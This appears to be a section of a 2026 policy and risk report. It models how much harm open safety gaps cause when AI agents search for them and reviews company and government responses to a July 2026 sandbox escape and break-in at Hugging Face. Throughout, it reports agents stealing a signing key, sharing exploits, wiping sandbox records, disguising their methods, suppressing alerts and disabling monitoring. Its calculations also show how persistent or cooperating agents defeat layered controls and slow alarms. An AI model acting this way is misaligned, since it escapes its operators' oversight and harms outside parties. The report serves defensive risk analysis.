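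Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk in July had been low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

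The review was fairly light because the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

In the terms of METR's earlier framework, the reassurance comes mostly from a lack of means. A lack of motive or opportunity would be safer to rely on, because AI companies try to make every new model more capable but are not trying to give it more motive or opportunity. But motive is hard to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on a company's alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training has improved its behaviour or only taught it to pass. Means could also grow quickly,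 and Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its own argument that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

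## How much an open gap costs when an agent searches for it

Operators often have to decide which gap to close first. The expected harm from leaving a gap open depends on how many times agents run before it is closed, how likely each run is to find it, and how much harm follows when one does. The figures in the examples are illustrative unless a source is named.

### Chance and search

Suppose an agent doing ordinary work would stumble on the password in the shared folder once in every million runs, and the company's agents run 10,000 times before anyone deletes it. The chance that an agent will find it at least once is about 1 per cent. If finding it would lead to a break-in to the customer database that cost £1 million, leaving the password there has an expected cost of about £10,000.

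Now suppose that in 2 per cent of runs the agent looks for a way round its limits, and that an agent that looks has a 1 per cent chance of finding the password. The chance that at least one agent finds it is

1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.01)^10,000 ≈ 86%

The expected cost is now about £860,000. If deleting the password and repairing everything that relied on it would take £50,000 of engineers' time, a company worried only about accidents should leave it alone, but a company whose agents search should fix it today. Neither search figure looks alarming by itself, since the agent searches in only 2 per cent of runs and finds something in only 1 per cent of those.

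More generally, let N be the number of runs, a the chance of an accident in each run, s the share of runs that search and f the chance that a searcher finds the gap. The chance that at least one run goes through the gap is roughly

1 − (1 − a − sf)^N

In the example, sf is 200 times as large as a, so the accidents hardly matter.

Searching also changes how urgent a repair is. If the company's agents run 1,000 times a day, the chances grow like this:

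| Time the gap stays open | Chance of an accident | Chance that a searching agent finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.1% | 18% |
| 1 week | 0.7% | 75% |
| 30 days | 3% | 99.8% |

A team that repairs its safety gaps once a month will fix nearly all of them in time if agents only find them by accident, but agents that search for gaps will almost always exploit them before the team makes its repairs.

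The harm also depends on how long the agent has before somebody notices. A break-in that costs £100,000 at once and £20,000 for every hour it continues would cost £210,000 in total if it were stopped after five and a half hours, and about £3.5 million if it were stopped after a week. OpenAI's agents had been back on the internet for eleven days in July before the company detected suspicious activity.

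### Layers that fall one at a time

Defence in depth is supposed to make these chances tiny. The best-known model of it comes from the psychologist James Reason, whose paper on medical accidents, *Human error* (2000), compares each layer of defence to a slice of Swiss cheese. The holes in the slices are always opening, shutting and moving, and harm usually follows only when holes in many slices line up for a moment. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends the same model for AI, using the example of infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing work well together although none is perfect.

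*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The chance that all the layers fail is the product of their individual chances of failure only if they fail independently. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compared seven alignment techniques and tentatively concluded that many of them share weaknesses.

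In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested the checks that companies put between an agent and its tools, using 560 actions that a safe system should block. Two AI judges each missed 10.5 per cent of these actions. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1 per cent of cases, but this happened in 5.2 per cent. A judge paired with a list of fixed rules missed 1.3 per cent, very close to what independence predicts. Adding more rules to the list cut its own misses by up to a fifth, but caught none of the actions that a set of three judges had all missed. A check's accuracy when tested alone is therefore a poor guide to how much safety it adds.

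*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to write and test software, suggests that the problem may get worse. It cites evidence that different AI models make more similar errors as they become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it.

But even independent layers can be much weaker than multiplying their failure rates would imply. Suppose each of three layers fails in 1 per cent of attempts. An agent that has to get through all three in a single attempt needs about 1,000,000 attempts on average, but one that keeps its progress needs about 100 for each layer, or 300 in total. Adding a fourth layer raises the first figure to 100 million and the second to 400.

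Reason's Swiss cheese model describes accidents, in which the holes have to line up because an accident can't get through one layer and resume later at the next. An agent that has stolen a password doesn't need the hole it came through to stay open. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, noted that the model draws attention to "randomness, as opposed to deliberate action". That emphasis suits a hospital that wants to stop blaming its nurses for incidents, but it is a serious limitation when an agent is searching for the holes.

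The July incident suggests that a group of agents can get round several independent controls at different times, although OpenAI argues that it would have to do so "simultaneously". One set of agents stole the package service's signing key on 13 July, and agents running on a different model used it six days later.

Operators can at least partly restore the multiplying effect of layers by regularly erasing the agent's progress. Suppose the agent makes 50 attempts a day, and every night the operators replace all passwords and rebuild every machine. The agent then has to pass all three layers within one day, and its chance of doing so is about 1.4 per cent. It will need roughly 3,600 attempts on average, twelve times as many as if it kept its progress.

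The reset has to cover everything the agent has saved. According to METR, some of the July agents tried to trigger a reset of their own sandboxes to wipe the record of what they had done. A reset would have restored an agent's memory to an earlier state but left its messages on the shared board.

### Catching the agent

An agent can make 300 attempts only if nobody stops it. Suppose each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of getting through a layer and a 5 per cent chance of setting off an alarm, after which the operators stop the agent. Otherwise it tries again. The agent passes the layer if it succeeds before it sets off the alarm, which happens with probability

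0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05) = 1/6

The agent passes all three layers with probability (1/6)^3, or about 0.5 per cent. This is a large improvement even though the alarm misses 95 per cent of attempts, because the agent has to make so many that the alarm usually catches one.

A company that runs 200 such agents is still in trouble. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − 1/216)^200 ≈ 60%

A fourth layer with the same alarm would reduce this to about 14 per cent. Keeping three layers but raising the chance of an alarm from 5 to 20 per cent per attempt would reduce it to about 2 per cent. In this example, the company would do better to improve its monitoring than to add a fourth layer.

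But these results depend on how quickly the alarm stops the agent. The next table shows what happens with the original 5 per cent alarm when the agent continues for a while after it goes off.

| Attempts the agent can still make after the alarm | Chance that one agent passes all three layers | Chance that at least one of 200 does |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 60% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 78% |
| 100 | 12% | Almost certain |

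A person needs time to read an alert, find out what it means and reach somebody with the authority to stop the run. An agent may be able to make 100 attempts in that time. If staff see the alert and let the run continue, as OpenAI's did in June, the alert has no effect and the agent again needs about 300 attempts.

### Agents that share what they find

The 200 agents in this calculation work alone, and each starts from the first layer. If they share passwords and methods, once one agent gets through a layer, all the others move on to the next. The outcome also depends on whether the operators stop only the agent that set off the alarm or all of them.

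| Agents | Chance of passing all three layers if operators stop only the agent they catch | Chance if the first alarm stops every agent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 working alone | 9% | Less than 0.5% |
| 20 sharing | 73% | 0.5% |
| 200 working alone | 60% | Less than 0.5% |
| 200 sharing | Almost certain | 0.5% |

Twenty agents that share their breakthroughs are more dangerous than 200 that don't. But if the first alarm stops every agent, 200 sharing agents are no more likely to get through than a single agent, because the group has to make three breakthroughs before any member makes a mistake. One false alarm would then interrupt the work of all 200, however, so operators will be tempted to stop only the agent that triggered it.

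This still understates what sharing can do, because it treats a failed agent as a loss to the group. METR found that some of the July agents sought out others that had nearly used up their budgets and pressed them to run experiments that could ruin their own chances but would give the rest useful information. So sharing may give agents better methods as well as more attempts, although METR could not tell how much it helped overall.

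### Closing some of the gaps

Suppose a company has ten gaps, any one of which is enough to reach the customer database, and an agent that searches for them has a 50% chance of finding each.

| Gaps still open | Chance that the searching agent gets in | Expected harm from accidents, compared with ten gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 100% |
| 5 | 97% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 20% |
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

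If the harm comes from accidents that are equally likely at each of the ten gaps, every repair removes a tenth of it, so a team that runs out of money after five repairs has still removed half. Against the searching agent, the same five repairs reduce the chance of a break-in by only about three percentage points. The last repair reduces it by 50 points, more than the first eight combined.

This is awkward because closing holes one at a time is what comes most naturally. When Perneger asked 85 safety professionals who knew Reason's model how to make a system safer, 89 per cent chose plugging a hole, and only 32 per cent chose adding a slice. (They could choose both.)

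*The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) describes how criminals sought out the gaps that remained after British banks replaced signatures with PINs. Fraud in shops fell, but criminals moved to foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection and to purchases where nobody had to present the card. The banks had expected some of this, but underestimated how quickly the criminals would switch and how much they would steal online.

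The contrast with accidents is sharp only when the agent is good at finding gaps. If the agent had a 1 per cent chance of finding each gap instead of 50 per cent, ten gaps would give it about a 10 per cent chance of getting in and five would give it about 5 per cent. Closing half the gaps would then remove about half the risk, as it does for accidents. But many weak agents can together be as effective as a strong one. If 200 such agents search independently, the chance that at least one gets in is almost 100 per cent with either five or ten gaps open.

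### Why the searcher has the advantage

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson imagined a large program with a million bugs, each of which would take an average of a billion hours of testing to find. In his example, Paddy wants to break into a British Army computer that runs the program, and he has time for 1,000 hours of testing a year. Brian has to stop him and has 10 million hours a year.

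After a year, Paddy, the attacker, should have found one bug and Brian, the defender, 10,000. But there are a million bugs, so the chance that Brian's 10,000 include Paddy's is only about 1 per cent. (Anderson gave Brian 100,000 bugs and a 10 per cent chance, but that doesn't follow from his starting figures, and the correct numbers make his argument stronger.) Brian would need about 700 million hours for an even chance of having found any particular bug. He does 10,000 times as much work as Paddy but will probably miss Paddy's bug, because he has to find that specific one, while Paddy can use any of the million.

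Agents would make things harder for Brian. If each agent tests as fast as Paddy, 1,000 agents could do 24,000 hours of testing in a day, which would take Paddy 24 years.

Anderson considered three ways out of this problem. The first is that perhaps only 1 per cent of the bugs affect security, but then Paddy needs only 100 times as much help, and a thousand agents would still find a serious bug about every four days. The other two are more promising. A single change may remove a large class of bugs, as a new compiler might if half of all the bugs came from the same kind of programming error. Or designers can make the security-critical part of the system small enough that they can find all its bugs.

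His argument also assumes that different testers find different bugs, which may be less true of AI models than of people. A company that searches its own systems with copies of the model it is about to run may find many of the gaps that the model would find later. This would help against the company's own agents, but much less against an outsider using another model. The company should measure how much the two sets of gaps overlap before relying on this method.

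In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian distinguished three ways a group of defenders can protect a city. If everyone works on one wall, its strength may depend on their total effort. If each person builds a stretch of the wall, the city is only as safe as the lowest stretch, which Varian called the weakest-link case. If each person builds a separate wall around the whole city, its safety depends only on the highest wall.

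Varian showed that when some people find the work more burdensome than others, adding people makes a total-effort system more reliable but a weakest-link system less reliable. A larger group is more likely to include somebody who does very little. A company whose agents use services run by many different teams often has a weakest-link system. If each team has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaving a serious gap, the chance of at least one gap is about 10 per cent with ten teams and about 63 per cent with 100.

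Agents that share their discoveries benefit from greater numbers because only the best of them has to succeed, whereas defenders do worse as they add teams.

Varian also modeled when an attacker gives up, with each side weighing the cost of more effort against what it stands to gain. The attacker stops trying if that cost, relative to the stakes, is lower for the defender, who then does just enough to keep him away. If it is lower for the attacker, he keeps up the pressure and the defender has to do everything possible.

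An agent is unusually persistent in searching for gaps because the operator pays for the agent's computing power. But the operator can also make searching less worthwhile to the agent. With a smaller budget, each attempt uses up more of the limited time the agent has for its task. Giving the agent credit for honestly reporting failure reduces what it gains by breaking in.

### When it makes sense to wait

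Böhme and Moore's essay also contains the best argument against rushing to close every gap. In their model, a company faces 25 possible attacks. It knows what each defence costs but is unsure which attack is cheapest. In each round, the attacker uses the cheapest attack still open, if it is profitable, and the company can then respond.

When uncertainty is moderate, a company that can invest only once builds 12 defences and earns a return of 31 per cent on its security spending. A company that can add defences later starts with nine. It suffers attacks in 6.1 per cent of rounds instead of 2.4 per cent, but its return rises to 53 per cent because it learns from the attacks where to spend. When uncertainty is high, a company that can invest only once builds no defences.

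Suppose a company has 25 gaps in its safety measures that cost £10,000 each to close, so closing them all would cost £250,000. Its agents would find and exploit five of them in a year. If the company waits and closes each gap only after a break-in, it pays for five break-ins and five repairs that year. Waiting is cheaper if each break-in costs less than £40,000.

Waiting is therefore often sensible when harms are small, visible and reversible. If an agent uses a gap to book too many gym classes, its operator learns about the gap and little harm is done. But Böhme and Moore assume that each attack costs the company $25,000, a small fraction of the $1 million asset it is protecting. A company could not safely learn this way if the first attack might destroy the asset.

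Böhme and Moore's model also assumes that defenders can see which attack succeeded and so know what to fix, but the agents in METR's July transcripts worked hard to disguise how they had obtained their answers. The model counts only the company's own losses, though Böhme and Moore acknowledge that the public may need to intervene when others bear the losses. In July, much of the harm fell on Hugging Face, which had no say in how long OpenAI waited.

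### What the agent learns from the gap

Leaving a gap open during training may also lead agents to search for gaps more often in later work, and these costs don't include that effect.

Suppose a gap in a training task raises the share of runs in which the agent searches for gaps from 2 to 3 per cent. The company has 20 unrelated gaps elsewhere, and an agent that searches has a 1 per cent chance of finding and using each one. Each gap costs the company £100,000 the first time an agent uses it and nothing after that. Over 1,000 runs, the expected loss from these 20 gaps rises from about £363,000 to about £518,000.

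The gap in the training task has therefore cost the company about £156,000, even if no agent did any damage through it. Closing the gap after training won't recover the money. An engineer who estimated the cost from what an agent could reach through the gap might have put it at zero.

### Unknown rates and unequal gaps

The least certain input to all these calculations is the share of runs in which the agent searches for a gap. If it is 0.02 per cent instead of 2 per cent, the chance that an agent finds the password within 10,000 runs falls from 86 per cent to 2 per cent. Nobody knows which figure is closer for ordinary office work. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched in July used the message board, which suggests a few per cent, but those agents were taking a test full of impossible tasks.

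The runs may also be less independent than the formula assumes, since they all use the same model. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the model can find the password at all, and that if it can, it succeeds in 10 per cent of searches. The average success rate is still 1 per cent, but the chance of a break-in over 10,000 runs is about 10 per cent instead of 86 per cent, because a model that lacks the ability will fail every time. If the company upgrades to a more capable model, the risk could jump from almost nothing to near certainty with no change in the gap.

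Partial repair looks better when some gaps are easier to find than others. If a searcher has a 90 per cent chance of finding one gap and a 1 per cent chance of finding each of nine others, its chance of getting in is 91 per cent. Closing the obvious gap reduces that chance to 9 per cent. A team that knows which gap is obvious should close it first and can reasonably take its time over the rest, but engineers may misjudge which gap an agent will try first.

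The table of repairs also assumes that operators close gaps one at a time. If eight of the ten gaps depend on the same network connection, cutting it closes all eight and reduces the searching agent's chance from 99.9 to 75 per cent. If all ten depend on it, the chance falls to zero. Reason made a similar point when he compared errors in hospitals to mosquitoes. People can swat them one by one, but it is better to drain the swamp. Closing gaps can therefore still be worthwhile, but the calculations give operators good reason to look for repairs that close many at once and to be suspicious of a long list of small ones.

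Companies could measure most of the missing numbers:

| What a company needs to know | How it could find out |
|---|---|
| How often agents search | Count attempts to go beyond permissions in ordinary work, and record the total number of runs |
| How likely a searcher is to find a gap | Plant harmless gaps in a sealed environment and test each new model on them |
| Whether layers fail together | Run the same dangerous actions past every layer and count those that all of them miss |
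| Whether agents keep their progress | Give a test agent a password, reset its environment and check what still works |
| How long an alarm takes to stop an agent | Set off an alarm without warning and time the response |
| Whether a gap has taught agents to search | Compare versions of the model from before and after it earned rewards through the gap |

Some of these tests need many runs. If 200 searching agents all fail to find a planted gap, the company can be fairly confident only that each search has less than about a 1.5 per cent chance of finding it. About 30,000 searches would all have to fail to show with the same confidence that the chance is below 0.01 per cent. Yang's measurements of how layers fail together did not include an opponent that adapted to the layers, so a company would need to repeat the test with agents that try to get through them.

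Timing the response to an alarm is much easier. A company could do it this week, without new research or a dangerous model. The company should measure the time until the last agent has stopped, since agents can keep making attempts after someone acknowledges the alert.

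## What it costs to close gaps and what has been done

A company gives up almost nothing by timing an alarm. Most other ways of dealing with a gap require it to give up something it wants, such as a realistic test, its engineers' time or its lead over a rival. Operators therefore often knowingly leave gaps open, sometimes for good reasons.

### Why operators leave gaps open

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) already had the means to prevent much of its agents' contact with real people in July 2026. AISI used fine-grained controls on network access in all its evaluations except the hacking tests, where it left the internet open so that agents could download the tools they needed.

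A list of approved websites would also have let agents download tools, but someone has to draw up such a list and keep it current. If the list omits a tool that a real attacker would use, the test will understate what the model can do. The institute switched off the developers' filters for much the same reason. Doing without a list and switching off filters were both common practice among evaluators.

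AISI admits that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access, a risk it had accepted with earlier models. This kind of gap is easy to miss because nobody has to do anything wrong to create it. An engineer who checked the network settings in July would have found them as the institute had intended, because only the models had changed. An operator can guard against this by setting an expiry date on each decision to accept a risk, or by reconsidering the decision whenever a more capable model arrives.

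Monitoring takes computing power and staff time. Before July, OpenAI focused its monitoring more on coding agents than on research agents. This was an understandable way to save effort, because coding agents work on real systems and the research agents were supposed to be in sealed sandboxes.

False alarms also take up staff time. Suppose a company runs 50,000 agents a day and its monitor wrongly flags one run in 100. Staff would face 500 false alarms a day. If each took half an hour to rule out, more than ten people would have to be on duty at all times. A less sensitive monitor that wrongly flagged one run in 10,000 would produce only five false alarms a day, but it would probably miss more of the real cases.

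Delay may be the largest cost. In August, OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold, "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. A company that stops to repair its sandboxes loses time immediately, but nobody records the savings from the break-in it prevents. Some of those savings go to outsiders, such as Hugging Face, who will never know they were at risk.

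### Repairs to known gaps

AISI's reforms target the gaps its agents used. It is building network controls into its hacking tests, and staff must now justify giving agents internet access, which they used to grant by default. It is also adding checks that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route, which should catch mistakes like the one in the July prompt. The institute is auditing its past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed.

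OpenAI removed the package service from its research sandboxes and began rebuilding the network around them. High-risk code from a model must now run inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that isolates the code from the real one. The sandbox and the surrounding cluster have separate network limits, so an agent that defeats one set still faces the other. OpenAI also prohibits high-risk work from reaching the internet through an intermediary, which is how the July agents reached it.

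Some work still needs material from the web, which OpenAI supplies through a service that stores copies of pages. Like the package service, it is shared and connected to the outside, so it could be exploited in the same way. OpenAI's design at least assumes that an attacker may compromise any single service, and the company is using its own models to look for weaknesses before its agents find them.

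OpenAI is also expanding its use of graders that judge how an agent did a task as well as whether it finished. They reward an agent for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. An agent rewarded this way may avoid exploiting even gaps that people have not found. OpenAI is also setting thresholds for intervening during training. Depending on how serious the misbehaviour is, staff may have to contain it immediately, correct it during the run or deal with it before the next run.

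GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a low rate in Gray Swan's December tests, which is consistent with these changes having worked. But the tests compared finished models, and OpenAI changed many things at once, so the results cannot show how much the new graders contributed.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, was unimpressed by the plan despite some good measures, and thought OpenAI wrongly saw its problem as "mostly prosaic". Three of the plan's four parts do concern infrastructure, monitoring and incident response, and only one concerns the models' behaviour. That balance is reasonable for preventing a repeat of July, since engineers know how to isolate a sandbox but nobody yet knows how to reliably train a model not to search for gaps. It offers less protection when the next model finds a kind of gap the plan's designers did not anticipate.

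### Stopping runs sooner

Operators can limit how long agents have to exploit a gap, even one the operators don't know about. OpenAI has set a limit of 30 minutes for its monitors to notify staff after detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, the system pages responders at any hour, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

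The pause rule matters more than the notification goal. It would have called for a pause after the alert of 27 June, when staff let the run continue. Under the rule, responders also don't have to prove that something dangerous is happening before they interrupt a colleague's expensive experiment.

OpenAI has since improved its ability to carry out such a decision. On 9 November it announced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads, according to its *Safety* news page. Nine days later, it described its current safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on that statement, OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Work also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

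On 19 July, OpenAI's responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the alert. If they now met both 30-minute limits, they would stop it about an hour after the monitor detected the activity. That would be a big improvement, but agents can still do a lot in an hour. They posted nearly 400 messages an hour during the first three hours of the July message board. The automatic stop is therefore the more valuable reform where it applies, and OpenAI wants to extend automatic shutdown to other severe problems.

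OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the July break-in. With the new pause rule, staff would have had plenty of time to prevent it.

The claim is plausible, but OpenAI worked it out afterwards, when it had already used hindsight to improve its reviews. If its current monitors benefited from the same lessons, they should do well on July's events but might do worse on unfamiliar ones. In a fairer test, one team would invent new kinds of misbehaviour, and the monitors would have to catch them without further tuning.

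In August, OpenAI required reasoning to be monitored in all training and tests where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. By 18 November it had extended monitoring to all internal uses involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

But monitoring can also have gaps. Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI disclosed a serious one in early October. Agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A fast response depends on receiving the alert, so the monitors need as much protection from the agents as anything else on the network.

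### Six weeks and fourteen days at Anthropic

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, describes what Anthropic was doing voluntarily and what Amodei wanted the law to require. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his main reasons, which were to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that he might extend it if progress was unsatisfactory by January.

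Some news reports confused the six-week training delay with a separate decision about releases. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) presented the six weeks as a delay to a model's release. But the passages it quotes show that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and had limited the internal use of another model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls. These two decisions limit the use of particular models while particular gaps remain, whereas the training delay postpones a model that does not exist yet.

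Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so much of the progress that would go into the next model continues too.

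Even if the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only three days, it gives security and alignment staff six more weeks before they have to deal with a stronger model. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that it is moving more than 100 others. If 100 people spend the six weeks on that work, they will do more than eleven person-years of it. That could close a lot of gaps, but it depends on what they work on, which Amodei's figures don't show.

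Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence of how much the delay hurt the company, but investors evidently didn't see it as a disaster.

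Anthropic's other new measure is a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei describes this as an experiment, and the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He wants the law to impose a longer wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days on models with significantly greater capabilities. The AI Futures Project estimated the median effect of both, assuming that companies kept them up as AI took over more of its own development:

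| Waiting period | Delay before AI can fully automate AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These estimates are very uncertain, and the one for the longer wait generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small model improvement. Even so, a two-week wait that companies apply repeatedly appears to slow progress more than a single six-week delay.

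In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) says the 14-day wait Amodei offers is hopelessly short. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and thinks Amodei's offer is like slowing to 85 when the driver ought to stop. He assumes that six more generations of Claude will come between the start of rapid self-improvement and a dangerous level of capability, which he considers optimistic. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days.

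A waiting period can also be judged by whether it gives people enough time to notice problems with a model before it helps build the next one. The wait is useful only if someone looks for problems during that time. In July, OpenAI's agents were back on the internet for 11 days before the company detected suspicious activity, so a 14-day wait would have been just long enough. Anthropic took about seven months to discover that one of its agents had broken into a real system in January, so even a 90-day wait would have been far too short.

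### The campaign for a slower pace

Workers in the industry had asked for more than voluntary delays. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories wanted governments to have a way to slow AI development before they needed one, though this would not have fixed the flaws in any company's sandbox.

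In September, Amodei argued that companies must slow their progress so that efforts to prevent harm can keep up. Goertzel (2026) reports in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly backed him, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously, and the White House pushed back. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* endorsed government intervention and joint action by the leading companies, and promised detailed proposals on the pace of progress "soon".

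Amodei's November essay is more specific. Besides the waiting period, he wants companies to assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or using one internally, and to accept outside testing. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum standard that states can exceed. Under his plan, the government could also block a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Of his proposals, this one would do the most about known gaps that a company is reluctant to fix, because the company could not continue until it had fixed them.

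Lifland supports the assessments and outside testing but thinks the plan is far too weak. He argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants an immediate pause on AI research and a serious attempt to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

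*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. The charge is plausible for outside testing and resident evaluators, which would cost a small company a much larger share of its budget than Anthropic and so could protect the leaders from competition. It fits the waiting period less well, since that would hold back whichever company had just built the most capable model and give its rivals time to catch up. A rule can also benefit the company that proposed it and still close gaps, so Sacks's charge is more a reason to examine which companies each requirement would burden than a reason to reject them all.

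As of early December 2026, Amodei's proposals were still only an outline for a law. The Democrats had just won the midterm elections, and Johnson notes that their House leader had promised to make AI regulation a priority.

### Auditors and the White House accord

The White House has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September, leading AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

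The auditors could therefore start work a month before the standards are final. They could still find gaps without them. An outsider who asked which tests ran without monitoring might have found OpenAI's biggest gap in an afternoon. But the accord lets companies hire their own auditors, which Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute had warned against.

Some companies already have outsiders on their premises. Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture access similar to that of its employees. OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that it was starting these assessments with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. People who work inside a company can notice a disabled monitor while it is still disabled, so the gap can be closed sooner if the company acts on what they report. An auditor who visits once a year mostly learns about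 such a gap from the records.

David Karpf, a critic of the industry, doubts that it will. Amodei had compared METR to bank regulators, but Karpf (2026) points out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that those regulators are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, while METR can only publish its findings. He also noted in September that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. The shares began trading on 19 November, and the company announced its training delay 11 days later.

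In September, OpenAI proposed a stricter rule for itself and other companies. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that they should have to document their safeguards before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, they would produce a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI admits that matching those industries' rigor is an aspiration. If the monitors were off, even an imperfect document would require someone to write that down, making the problem harder to overlook than if nobody had checked the setting.

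### California's lawsuit

California is the first government in this report to seek penalties over the July break-in. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). The state is suing under its law against unfair business practices and also claims that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

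The possible fines in California's lawsuit against OpenAI look small, but the state also wants the company to surrender any profits from the alleged violations, which could cost it far more. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state is seeking $2,500 from each of two defendants for every proven violation. It also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the fines would total $400,000 for the two defendants together, roughly what METR's free use of OpenAI's models was worth during its investigation. A court could count violations differently.

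Fines for what happened in July would only assign blame for gaps that OpenAI has mostly closed. They might persuade other companies to close theirs, but a company that expects to pay $400,000 for a break-in has little reason to delay a training run. The court orders that California is seeking could do more, because they could require OpenAI to keep safeguards that are now voluntary.

The suit has already produced information. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of at least 80 incidents. If so, a state that could demand answers learned of about three times as many incidents as the public had. But the complaint also relies partly on problems that OpenAI itself had published, including the agents' ability to disable monitoring, so lawyers at other companies may conclude that it is safer to publish less. The suit was less than three weeks old in early December, and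 the court's response was still a long way off.
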